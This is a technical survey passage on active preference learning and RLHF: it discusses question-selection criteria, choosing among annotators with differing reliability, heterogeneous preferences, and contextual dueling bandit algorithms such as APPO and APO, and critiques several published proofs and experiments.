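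Vendrov and colleagues also measured regret, the utility a simulated user loses by getting a method's recommendation instead of their favourite film. Over 100 trials, the exhaustive search had the lowest regret after two questions, but not later. The exhaustive search and the gradient method both needed six questions to cut regret from nearly 0.3 to 0.03. A much simpler method, which draws two utility functions from the belief and asks the user to compare the favourite film under each, needed five. Another method, which searched only the five films with the highest expected utility, did best on the first question but needed nine to reach the same regret. Vendrov and colleagues attribute its slower progress to myopia, though confining every question to five films may also have contributed.

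Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, studied systems that show users a set of items and ask which they prefer. They found that if the user answers without error and can keep the chosen item, the best set to recommend is also the myopically best question. This is because, if the system replaces each item in the best question with the item it would recommend after the user chose it, a user choosing from the new set does at least as well as one who answered the original question and accepted the recommendation. The system therefore doesn't need to show poor items just to learn from the answer.

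The result is only approximate for Boltzmann-rational users, and it accounts only for the next answer. It also suggests a fast algorithm, which repeats the replacement until the set stops changing. On a dataset of 506 items, an exact search for the best question took two weeks, while this algorithm took 0.05 seconds. However, the algorithm can settle on a set that is not the best.

### Scoring questions by what they teach

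Many reward-learning systems choose the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the utility function, without calculating the value of any decision. Different measures of that reduction can lead them to choose very different questions.

*Volume removal* starts from the Bayesian update before rescaling. Multiplying every candidate's probability by the likelihood of answer r leaves a total of P(r), so the answer has "removed" 1 − P(r). Averaged over the answers, the score is

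1 − Σᵣ P(r)².

When a question has two possible answers, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the agent considers both equally probable. A question that compares an item with itself always meets this condition, but its answer halves every candidate's probability, and rescaling then restores the original belief.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that a question with identical options always has the highest possible volume-removal score. (One line of their proof averages squared probabilities where it should square the average, but the bound holds either way.) They argue that volume removal has worked in practice because the optimisers that search for questions usually get stuck before they find this useless question. The questions they do find can still be hard to answer. For example, a robot that is equally unsure about every speed from 0 to 10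 metres per second might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

*Mutual information*, also called expected information gain, is the expected fall in entropy. It equals

H(answer) − average over U of H(answer | U).

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the teacher will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew U, because the teacher makes errors. When both options are identical, each term is 1 bit and the score is 0. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that using the first term alone, as is common in other kinds of machine learning, would select questions that people answer noisily.

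The table compares three questions for the agent that must choose between A and B. It cannot choose items C or D. The gap between C and D is +4 or −4 with equal probability, and knowing it gives the agent no information about A or B.

| Question | Volume removal | Mutual information | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A? | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 |
| A or B? | 0.48 | 0.20 bits | 0.10 |
| C or D? | 0.50 | 0.87 bits | 0 |

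Only one of the questions could change what the agent does, and volume removal ranks it last. Mutual information does not select the uninformative question, but it selects the one about C and D, because the ​teacher will answer it reliably and the agent cannot predict the answer. Expected value of information (EVOI) is the only one of the three criteria that selects the useful question.

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with mutual information on four simulated tasks: an abstract control system, a car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They drew 100 reward functions at random and simulated a noisy user for each. Both methods chose from 500,000 candidate questions. With mutual information, the learned weights aligned with the true ones faster on all four tasks, and users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on.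 Mutual information still did better when users could also answer "about equal".

The team then asked 15 people about the car and the tossing robot and 12 about a real Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. People rated the mutual-information questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05). The groups were small, but this is better evidence than the simulations because real people may not follow the choice rule.

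Bıyık and colleagues also propose a stopping rule: subtract a penalty from each question's mutual information, and stop when even the best question scores below zero. They claim that this rule is optimal, but their proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance. Suppose a user drinks either red or white wine and likes it either sweet or dry, with all four combinations equally probable. If the agent asks which colour the user drinks, the user answers correctly 89% of the time, so the answer gives the agent 0.5 bits. If the agent asks the user to compare a sweet red with a dry red, a red drinker answers truthfully and a white drinker answers at random, which also gives 0.5 bits. Comparing two whites gives the same amount, with the roles reversed. If those are the only questions and each has a penalty of 0.6 bits, the rule stops immediately. But asking for the colour and then comparing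 two wines of that colour gives 0.5 + 0.89 = 1.39 bits, which is more than the total penalty of 1.2.

The same gap affects their claim that choosing one question at a time is nearly as informative as choosing the best sequence. In later work, Bıyık and coauthors acknowledge that no such guarantee is known for mutual information when each question may depend on earlier answers.

A designer who sets a cost in bits must also decide how much utility a bit is worth. *QUIVER* (2026) chooses between asking about preferences and running an expensive evaluation of a design by comparing their expected improvement per unit of cost. It scores preference questions by expected reduction in entropy and evaluations by expected gain in utility. It treats these scores as comparable, although they are in different units and a bit of information about C and D improves no decision.

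Despite these problems, mutual information is convenient because the agent can estimate it from samples of its belief, without finding the best decision after each answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces a way to draw such samples for neural network reward models, so mutual information can be used with them too.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

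A third aim, between learning the whole utility function and improving a single decision, is to learn the function well enough to predict how it would make an agent behave. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer choose a measure of how similarly two reward functions make an agent behave. For each possible question, their method works out what the belief over reward functions would be after each possible answer, and calculates the average similarity of two reward functions drawn from that belief. It then asks the question with the highest expected average. Once all the remaining candidates make the agent behave alike, further questions add nothing, even if the candidates' weights still differ.

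The experiments compared reward functions using three measures. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second, called EPIC, is a distance designed to ignore differences that leave the best policy unchanged. The third compares how strongly the functions favour each of a set of possible behaviours. In every experiment, the agent learned the reward function in one setting and needed it in another. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and gave the better answer about 95% of the time.

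- In an artificial task with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the second setting. Over 50 random reward functions, the first and third measures both beat mutual information.
- A simulated robot had to learn where to hold a spoon for a patient, from 20 possible positions. It asked about the movements of one model of arm and then had to judge those of another. All three measures beat mutual information over 100 runs.
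- In the last experiment, the method asked about the writing quality of Reddit comments in a forum on veterinary questions and had to judge comments in a philosophy forum. The first and third measures again won over 50 runs. The first came out ahead even when the third was used to score the results, perhaps because choosing one question at a time only approximates the real aim.

Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85%. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because its measures used examples from the second setting while the mutual-information method had no information about that setting. The experiments therefore show the benefit of including information about where the reward will apply in the selection rule. They provide less evidence about what would happen if both settings were the same. No people answered any of the questions in the experiments.

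Recent methods narrow the target of their questions in other ways. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a system that asks clinicians to compare outcomes. Its questions target a single quantity, the proportion of patients of a given kind for whom a treatment is preferable, because that proportion alone determines the best treatment policy. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses mutual information to direct a robot's questions towards task features that its instructions left unspecified.

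### When the criteria disagree

When an agent is most uncertain about something that cannot change what it does, the question that most reduces its uncertainty is not the one that most improves its decision. In the example with a utility u between 0 and 1 and an alternative known to be worth 0.6, asking whether u is above 0.5 gives 1 bit of information. Asking whether u is above 0.6 gives only 0.97 bits but improves the decision more. Asking whether u is above 0.2 gives 0.72 bits and does not improve the decision at all. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem in learning by demonstration, where a method that seeks information about the reward may ask for precise values in states that the learner already knows to avoid.

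Learning more about the utility function than the current decision requires is useful when the agent will face decisions it cannot yet list. In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, a program shops for flights on behalf of Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The program already selects the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop one, so asking about overnight flights cannot improve today's purchase. But it has not learned how Alice feels about them, and next time it may buy a cheap overnight flight that she dislikes. It can learn her preference by asking her to choose between rules that would select a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one, even though both are worse than the flight she will actually take. Maximising the expected value of information (EVOI) would lead to the same question if the calculation included those later purchases, but that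 requires a forecast of which flights will be available.

The other is that the useful information comes in pieces. In the example with two flats, the question about stairs has no myopic EVOI, but its answer gives the program 0.31 bits about whether the second flat suits the client. A program that maximises information about the flat's suitability would ask about stairs, and could then ask about noise. If the flat suited only clients who minded both or neither, the first answer would give no information about its suitability, and this program would get stuck too. A program that maximises information about the client's whole utility function would still ask, since each answer reveals one bit about the client, but it would rate a question about the colour of the front door just as highly.

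## Choosing among teachers who differ in reliability

A teacher who never errs chooses item A over item B whether A is better by 2 or by 0.5, so the agent can learn the size of the gap only from a teacher who makes mistakes. If a teacher with β = 1 gives twenty independent answers, the agent should expect two or three mistakes when the gap is 2 and seven or eight when it is 0.5, so it can usually tell which gap is the true one. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues argue that an agent can often learn more from a less rational teacher.

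But a teacher who makes too many mistakes is as bad as one who makes too few. The table shows how many bits of information one answer gives when the agent considers two gaps equally likely.

| Teacher's β | Says "A" if the gap is 2 | Says "A" if the gap is 0.5 | Is the gap 2 or 0.5? | Is the gap 2 or −2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 51.2% | 0.001 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 0.067 bits | 0.473 bits |
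| 2 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 0.108 bits | 0.870 bits |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99.3% | 0.003 bits | nearly 1 bit |
| Never errs | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A more accurate teacher is always preferable for finding out which item is better, but a teacher with a β of about 2 is best here for finding out how much better it is.

### Picking the teacher for the next answer

Barnett and colleagues turn this into a selection rule. Given a pair of items, the agent considers each teacher in turn, works out the belief that each possible answer would produce, and scores that belief by its distance from the truth. It then asks the teacher with the lowest expected score:

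β\* = argmin over β of E[M(P(w | answer), w)].

Here w is the list of weights and M is the score. The agent does not know the true weights, so it averages over its current belief about them and over the answers that each candidate w makes likely.

They try two scores. *Squared error* is the average squared distance between the true weights and weights drawn from the new belief. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true weights under the new belief. The average squared error is twice the expected variance of the new belief, and the average log loss is its expected entropy. The log-loss rule therefore picks the teacher whose answer has the highest mutual information with the weights, the same criterion other researchers use to pick questions.

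Volume removal would be a bad way to choose teachers. Barnett and colleagues reject it, saying that a higher β removes more volume without necessarily making the belief more accurate. A more obvious problem with the score defined earlier is that a teacher at the other extreme, who answers at random, always gets the maximum of 0.5 because both answers are equally probable.

The earlier example with gaps of +2, +0.5 and −1 shows how the best teacher can change from one question to the next. The agent's belief about the gap starts with a variance of 1.5. One answer from an error-free teacher would reduce this to 0.38 on average, while one from a teacher with β = 1 would reduce it only to 1.11, so the agent should ask the error-free teacher. Suppose the answer is "A". The gap is now +2 or +0.5 with equal probability, and the variance is 0.56. Another error-free answer would not reduce the variance,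 because the agent already knows what the answer will be. A teacher with β = 1 would reduce it to 0.51 on average, and one with β = 2 would reduce it to 0.49.

Barnett and colleagues find the same pattern when the belief about the gap is a normal distribution. If the distribution is centred on zero, or very wide, the agent learns most from a teacher with a high β, because the answer rules out many possible values of the gap. If it is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero, the agent can already guess which item is better, so a teacher with a lower β is more informative.

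They tested the rule on the restaurant problem. Each of the three weights could take values from −10 to 10, and all combinations were equally likely at the start. There were 21 simulated teachers, with β from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.2. At each of 100 steps, the program drew two restaurants at random, and the agent chose a teacher and updated its belief from the answer. They repeated this 100 times with new true weights each time, giving every method the same pairs of restaurants.

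Both versions of the rule beat always asking the teacher with the highest β, always asking the one with β = 1, and choosing at random. Each version did best on the score it was designed to minimise. The most informative β was high at the start and fell as the belief narrowed, because the agent first needed to know which restaurant in a pair was better, and later how much better it was.

These values of β are hard to interpret without the scale of the utilities. Two random restaurants differ in cleanliness by 3 points on average, and a typical weight has a magnitude of 5, which gives a utility gap of 15. A teacher with β = 1 would get such a pair wrong about once in three million answers, and one with β = 0.2 about 5% of the time. The β = 1 teacher was therefore close to error-free on most pairs in this experiment, although writers often treat β = 1 as the standard noisy teacher.

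### When mistakes are useful

The argument holds only if teachers make more mistakes when items are closer in value. Suppose a teacher misreads one question in ten, whatever the items are, and otherwise answers correctly. If A is the better item, this teacher says "A" 90% of the time whether the gap in value is 2 or 0.5, so the agent learns nothing about the size of the gap.

Even if teachers do make more mistakes on close pairs, the agent needs the right formula to convert the frequency of mistakes into a utility gap. Suppose a teacher prefers A to B 62% of the time and C to D 99.9% of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, the second gap is 14 times the first. Under a rule based on the normal distribution, it is only 10 times. The agent must also know β, or it would mistake a teacher's carelessness for a small gap.

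The size of the gap must also matter to the decision. If the agent only has to choose A or B, an error-free answer tells it which to choose, and no other teacher can do better. With gaps of +2, +0.5 and −1, the expected value of information (EVOI) is 0.33 for an error-free answer and 0.10 for an answer from a teacher with β = 1.

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the sizes of the utilities do matter, not just their order. A program recommends conferences to a student, who reads one paper from the chosen conference. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. At one conference, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% about theory. At another, 20% are about applications and 80% about benchmarks. The first conference is better, with an average value of 6.6 against 5.6. If application papers were worth 6, the second would be better,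 with 5.2 against 5.0. The order of the three kinds of paper is the same in both cases, so a professor who never errs when comparing two kinds would give the same answers in both, and the program could not use them to tell which conference is better.

They conclude that asking a professor with β = 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than asking one with β = 50. This is true, but the professor with β = 0.01 is hardly any use either. This professor prefers applications to benchmarks 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% of the time if it is 1. If the true gap is 3, the program would typically need about 60,000 of this professor's answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 for a gap of 3 over a gap of 1, compared with about 18 answers from a professor with β = 1.

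The program could also learn the size of the gap from the accurate professor by offering a choice between a benchmark paper and a gamble with a 60% chance of an application paper and a 40% chance of a theory paper. The gamble is worth 5.2 if application papers are worth 8, and 4 if they are worth 6. The benchmark paper is worth 5, so one error-free answer separates the two cases. The standard gambles in the prenatal testing program work the same way. An agent can also learn the ratios between the weights, though not their overall size, from error-free comparisons between many different restaurants. A noisy teacher is therefore most valuable when the agent can only ask about a few fixed items.

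### Estimating β from a shared comparison

An agent can compare teachers of unknown reliability by asking them all the same question many times. Each teacher's log-odds of answering correctly equal that teacher's β times the utility gap, so the agent can work out each β only if it knows the gap. Otherwise it learns only the ratios between the teachers' βs.

The simulation in which Freedman and colleagues checked this method was an easy test, since one teacher's β was a hundred times the other's.

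An agent needs many answers to distinguish teachers of similar reliability. The number is lowest when the teacher gets the shared comparison right about 92% of the time, and even then the agent needs about 230 answers to estimate β with a standard error of 10%. No single comparison can produce that accuracy in every teacher. Real people would also remember their earlier answers, so in practice an agent would have to combine answers about many pairs.

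The unknown scale does not matter if the agent only has to identify the most informative teacher. The agent can measure all utilities, including those in its prior, in units of the shared gap, and the rule from Barnett and colleagues will pick the same teacher. The scale does matter when someone combines the estimated β with utilities measured in other units. Freedman and colleagues treat Covid-19 tests as teachers and convert each test's published sensitivity into a β, which is 1.32 for antigen tests. With a gap of 1, an antigen test would be right 79% of the time. But the utilities of patients' symptoms in the same model run from 0.5 to 8, and with a gap of 7.5 the test would be wrong only about once in 20,000 comparisons. Real antigen tests are much less accurate, so the β estimates seem to assume a gap of 1 that does not match the rest of the model.

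### Why teachers disagree

Freedman and colleagues note that in three well-known projects that trained language models on human feedback, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Mistakes alone could explain this, because two people with the same utility function would disagree about that often if each answered correctly 75% to 87% of the time. People who never make mistakes would also disagree about that often if 13% to 25% of them wanted the opposite of what the rest want.

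One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask the same person the same question twice. If mistakes cause the disagreement, and people do not remember their first answer, they will contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If people want different things, each person's answers will be consistent.

A teacher can also be more reliable on some subjects than on others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, model this by letting β depend on the question. Each simulated teacher has an area of expertise where β is highest, and β is lower for questions further from it. They used four such teachers to train two simulated robots, one that balances a pole on a cart and one that walks. The learning algorithm, PEBBLE, fits a reward model to comparisons between short clips of behaviour.

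The table gives the mean final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Teacher | Choice of clips to compare | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree most | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Reward models disagree most | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Most similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both criteria combined | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

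Asking the most expert teacher more than tripled the reward for walking. The gain for pole balancing is less certain because the runs varied widely. Comparing similar clips was meant to avoid questions that span two areas, on which no teacher is an expert. For pole balancing, this method hurt performance when used alone, perhaps because the agent learns little from nearly identical clips.

Barnett and colleagues found that always asking the teacher with the highest β was not the best policy. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's results do not necessarily contradict this, because β was never above 1 in their experiments, so even the experts could make mistakes on close pairs. PEBBLE also treats every answer as equally reliable, so it cannot give less weight to a teacher who errs more often. Daniels-Koch and Freedman did not test a rule that selects teachers by expected information.

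Daniels-Koch and Freedman also gave the algorithm each teacher's true β for each question, which no one would know for real people. The experiment therefore measures how much an agent could gain from knowing who is expert in what, but doesn't test a way for the agent to learn this. A shared comparison gives a teacher's β only for questions like that one. They propose inferring expertise from how much a teacher's answers to similar questions vary, but report that their early attempts suggest the problem is hard.

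### When teachers want different things

There is still one utility function to learn when teachers disagree only because of mistakes or patchy expertise, but there are several if the teachers have different values. Pooling their answers can hide that difference in values.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Boltzmann model cannot represent every mixture of Boltzmann-rational teachers. In a single model, any three items must satisfy

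P(1 ≻ 2) P(2 ≻ 3) P(3 ≻ 1) = P(1 ≻ 3) P(3 ≻ 2) P(2 ≻ 1).

Both sides reduce to the same expression in the three utilities. Equivalently, the odds multiply. If 1 beats 2 at odds of 3 to 1 and 2 beats 3 at 3 to 1, then 1 must beat 3 at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Suppose half the teachers almost always rank 1 above 2 above 3, and the other half answer at random. Then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 1 beats 3 each about 75% of the time, but no single set of utilities gives 75% for all three.

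All the teachers in this example could have the same utility function and differ only in β, so a poor fit does not prove that their values differ. The misfit can also be very small. In the proof's example, one teacher assigns the three items rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other assigns 1, 2 and 4. A single model fitted to the pooled comparisons of items 1 and 2 and of items 2 and 3 would predict that item 3 beats item 1 91.9% of the time, and the true figure is 91.7%.

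Small errors matter more when the answers are nearly unanimous. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) uses the same odds formula in an example where item i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. The model then predicts that i beats j 67% of the time. If i beat k 98% of the time instead, the prediction would be 50%.

An agent that knows who gave each answer can avoid the misfit by using a separate choice model for each teacher. Without names, it cannot even work out which item has the higher average utility. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 3 units. B is better by 0.2 on average, but with β = 1, people choose A 52.6% of the time, about as often as they would if everyone preferred A by 0.1. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous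 comparisons, however many there are.

Linking two answers from the same person helps. In the mixed population, someone asked twice would choose A both times 37% of the time, compared with 28% if everyone had the same mild preference. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, and then to correct the training of a language model, though only approximately. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons from a mixed group cannot identify the types of annotator in it. Doing so requires rankings of three or more responses, which also link several judgements to one person.

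Even an agent that knew every teacher's utility function would need a way to combine them. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average, and they prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums rank the options the same way whatever constant is added to each person's utilities. This matters because comparisons leave those constants unknown. A rule that helps whoever is worst off does not have this property, because adding 100 to one person's utilities can change who is worst off. But comparisons also leave the scale of each person's utilities unknown. If the agent assumes that everyone has β = 1, it will mistake careful answers for strong preferences and give careful people more influence on the average.

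Developers who pool the answers are also choosing, intentionally or not, how to combine people's values. Shirali and colleagues show that standard training ranks each response by how often a random person would prefer it to a random alternative. In one of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but training favours them because they win 50.3% of comparisons against either of the others. A single Boltzmann model fits these frequencies exactly, so a developer would see no sign of a problem.

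The ranking can also depend on which alternatives people see. Using estimated utilities for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking of answers for 306 of the questions. They call how to combine people's utilities a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Freedman and colleagues assume that all their teachers share one utility function, and leave that question to social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

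If teachers don't share the same utility function, choosing a teacher also means choosing whose values count. An agent that estimates each teacher's reliability, β, from a shared comparison, and takes the majority's choice as correct, will mistake people with minority tastes for unreliable teachers and may stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β could exclude some groups, and suggest checking the estimates for demographic bias and setting rules for how questions are divided among teachers.

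## The problem as a contextual bandit

The agent with the apples and bananas faces the same two levers on every turn. A language model gets a new prompt each time, and a good response to one prompt is usually a bad response to another. A *contextual bandit* describes problems of this kind. In round t the agent sees a context xₜ, which comes from a fixed probability distribution, picks an action yₜ and earns the utility r(xₜ, yₜ). Its actions have no effect on later contexts. Its regret after T rounds is the utility it loses by not always picking the best action for the context:

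Regret(T) = Σₜ [max over y of r(xₜ, y) − r(xₜ, yₜ)].

In a *contextual dueling bandit* the agent picks two actions, y¹ and y², and learns only which one a teacher prefers. The teacher here is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and compares r(x, y¹) with r(x, y²). Regret is still measured in units of the hidden utility, so the agent can never calculate it. Researchers either prove a bound on it or measure it in simulations where they set the true utilities.

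Definitions of regret also differ on whether both actions count. If the best action is worth 5 and the agent offers one worth 4 and one worth 1, its regret is 1 when only the first counts and 2.5 when the average counts.

### Prompts, responses and annotators

In single-turn training of a language model, the prompt is the context, the response is the action, and the annotator's comparison of two responses is the feedback. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, justify this framing by noting that annotators rank responses based only on the current prompt. They remove the last layer of a pretrained model so that it outputs d known features φ(x, y) for each prompt x and response y, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(x, y) = w\*·φ(x, y).

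Logistic regression on the comparisons gives an estimate ŵ. Zhu and colleagues prove that its error after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), but they measure the error only in directions that the comparisons span.

A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can do badly when the estimate has large errors in poorly covered directions. A response that rarely appears in the data can look excellent by luck, and the policy will pick it. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which this policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above one. On the same problem, a *pessimistic* policy, which scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data, has a loss that shrinks as 1/√n. In simulations of this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the pessimistic policy improved as predicted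 and the other did not.

Zhu and colleagues also studied annotators who rank several responses at once. The developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the pairs as if they were separate answers. In simulations, fitting each ranking as a whole gave smaller errors with four responses and had a larger advantage with nine, so a learner can save some labels without choosing which questions to ask.

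Pessimism is for an agent that can't collect more data. An agent that can still ask annotators questions can ask about the responses it knows least about. Zhu and colleagues suggest having annotators compare the pair of responses whose difference in features is least covered by past comparisons.

### Asking only when unsure

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, study an agent that cannot choose its prompts but can choose whether to request a label. Their algorithm, APPO, has some extra machinery for updating its policy. Without that machinery, each round has four steps:

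1. Fit ŵ by logistic regression to the comparisons labelled so far, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.
2. Draw one response to the new prompt at random as a baseline. For every other response, let φ be the difference between its features and the baseline's. Compute the estimated advantage ŵ·φ and its uncertainty u = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ is a matrix that summarises the labelled pairs.
3. Choose the response with the highest optimistic advantage, ŵ·φ + cu, where c is a constant.
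4. If u is at most a threshold Γ, give that response without asking. Otherwise ask the annotator to compare it with the baseline, and add φφᵀ to Σ.

The matrix Σ starts as λ times the identity matrix, for a small positive λ. With high probability, the true weights lie in the *confidence ellipsoid*, the set of all w with (w − ŵ)ᵀΣ(w − ŵ) ≤ c². Every w in this set predicts an advantage within cu of the estimate, so u measures how unsure the agent is about a pair.

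Suppose there are two features, politeness and accuracy, with λ = 1, and the agent has asked 24 questions about pairs that differ by 1 in politeness and not at all in accuracy. Σ then has 25 and 1 on its diagonal. For another pair that differs only in politeness, by 1, u is 1/√25 = 0.2. For a pair that differs only in accuracy, by 1, u is still 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent would now respond without asking in the first case and ask in the second. The value of u does not depend on the annotator's answers, so the agent can compute it before asking.

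### Why the requests stop

In this example the agent needs 24 questions about politeness and 24 about accuracy, after which no pair that differs in just one of them by up to 1 can exceed the threshold. Real pairs differ in many features at once, but a similar argument works. Each request multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + u², which is more than 1 + Γ². After n requests the determinant is therefore more than (1 + Γ²)ⁿ times its starting value. But if no feature difference is longer than L, the determinant can grow only by a factor of (1 + nL²/(dλ))ᵈ, because each request adds at most L² to the sum of the diagonal entries. So

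n ln(1 + Γ²) ≤ d ln(1 + nL²/(dλ)).

The left side grows linearly in n and the right side only logarithmically, so n is bounded. With two features, λ = 1, L = 1 and Γ = 0.2, the agent can make at most 245 requests, regardless of which prompts arrive or how many.

The agent must also avoid losses in the rounds when it makes no request. In these rounds u is at most Γ, so the chosen response's optimistic advantage exceeds its true advantage by at most 2cΓ. The chosen response's optimistic advantage is also at least as high as the best response's, which is at least as high as the best response's true advantage. The chosen response is therefore at most 2cΓ worse than the best one. Let Δ be the smallest non-zero gap between the best response to a prompt and any other response to it, over all prompts. Ji and colleagues set Γ low enough that 2cΓ is less than Δ. Any response less than Δ worse than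 the best one must be equally good, so the agent loses nothing in these rounds.

This requires a threshold of about Δ/√d. Ignoring logarithms, Ji and colleagues obtain at most about d²/Δ² requests and a total regret of about d²/Δ. Neither depends on the number of rounds, T. They compare this with an earlier algorithm for linear contextual dueling bandits, which needs a label every round and has regret that grows as d√T.

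The proof for APPO has a gap. APPO checks whether a pair is uncertain and, if so, replaces the first response with a new one from its policy before asking. The new pair may already be familiar, and then the determinant hardly grows and the counting argument does not apply. The four-step version above avoids this by asking about the pair it checked.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the gap Δ, which the designer has to know in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values. This looks hopeless for language, since one slightly clumsy phrase makes a response only a tiny bit worse. Even with a generous Δ of 0.1, d = 4,000 features gives a d²/Δ² of 1.6 billion labels. In the conference version, Ji and colleagues call the regret bound "instance-dependent", which describes it better than their original term, "constant".

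Another large factor in these bounds comes from the range of the rewards. A teacher rarely errs when one response is much better than the other, so the teacher's choices reveal little about the size of the gap. According to *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, every earlier algorithm for online RLHF needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the reward range. The paper proposes an algorithm, SE-POPO, to avoid this, and gives questions with objectively correct answers as an example of heavily skewed preferences.

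Finally, Ji and colleagues count regret only for the first response. The second is a random baseline, so the agent would lose utility in every round if users also had to read it and cared about its quality.

### Choosing the prompts as well

Developers who pay annotators can usually choose which prompts to send them, and the responses being labelled need not reach any user. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) models this situation. In each round the agent picks a context and two actions, and its score is the loss of its final policy in the context where that policy does worst.

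Their method estimates the *Borda function*, the probability that an action beats a random one in the same context. For a Boltzmann-rational teacher, the action with the highest Borda value also has the highest utility. The agent keeps an upper and a lower bound on this probability for every action. It selects the context with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound, takes the action with the highest upper bound there, and has the teacher compare it with a random action. The final policy picks the action that had the highest lower bound at any point.

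Mehta and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks roughly as 1/√T if the reward and Borda functions are both smooth enough. They tested the method on artificial reward functions, using 500 comparisons, the first 25 of them random. It had lower median and maximum regret than methods that chose contexts at random, whether or not those methods used the same rule for choosing actions. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Active Exploration* (Mehta and Das, 2023), a fuller paper, extends the approach to language models and reports better results than several baselines with fewer comparisons on three real datasets.

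Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, object to choosing the second action at random, because a random response nearly always loses to a good one and the agent learns little from the comparison. Their algorithm, APO, chooses the prompt and both responses to maximize the uncertainty u. It weights past comparisons by how informative their answers were likely to be. The loss on the worst prompt again shrinks as 1/√T, without any assumption about the Borda function.

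They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, each prompt has two responses, described by two features. The first response's features minus the second's are (1, 0) for all but one of N prompts and (−½, √3/2) for the remaining one. The true weights make the first response better by ln(N − 1) on every prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random questions, there is at least a 98% chance that the agent never asks about the unusual prompt and the annotator always prefers the first response. Logistic regression then puts all the weight on the first feature, so the agent picks the wrong response to the unusual prompt, which is worse by about 9.2. An agent that asks where u is largest would ask about that prompt within the first two rounds.

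How much this matters depends on how we score the policy. The agent in this example makes a mistake on one prompt in 10,000, so its average loss is below 0.001. For everyday use, random sampling did almost perfectly, but if the unusual prompt is a medical emergency, the worst case is the right measure.

### How many labels the methods saved

Das and colleagues report that APO needed far fewer comparisons than random selection on a simple task in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes film reviews and the simulated user prefers positive ones. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. GPT-2 trained with a reward model based on 10% of the comparisons, also chosen by APO, beat GPT-2 trained with the reward model based on the random 40% in about 60% of cases.

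Das and colleagues found the same 60:40 advantage for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on dialogues, but they built this test in a way that favours active selection. Of the 8,000 training comparisons, 4,500 were between responses with nearly equal rewards and only 1,000 (12.5%) had a clear winner, compared with about 19% in the pool they drew from. The researchers say that random sampling is more likely to do badly on such a set. A sentiment classifier and a reward model supplied the answers in these two experiments, so neither experiment tested how well the method works when people make mistakes.

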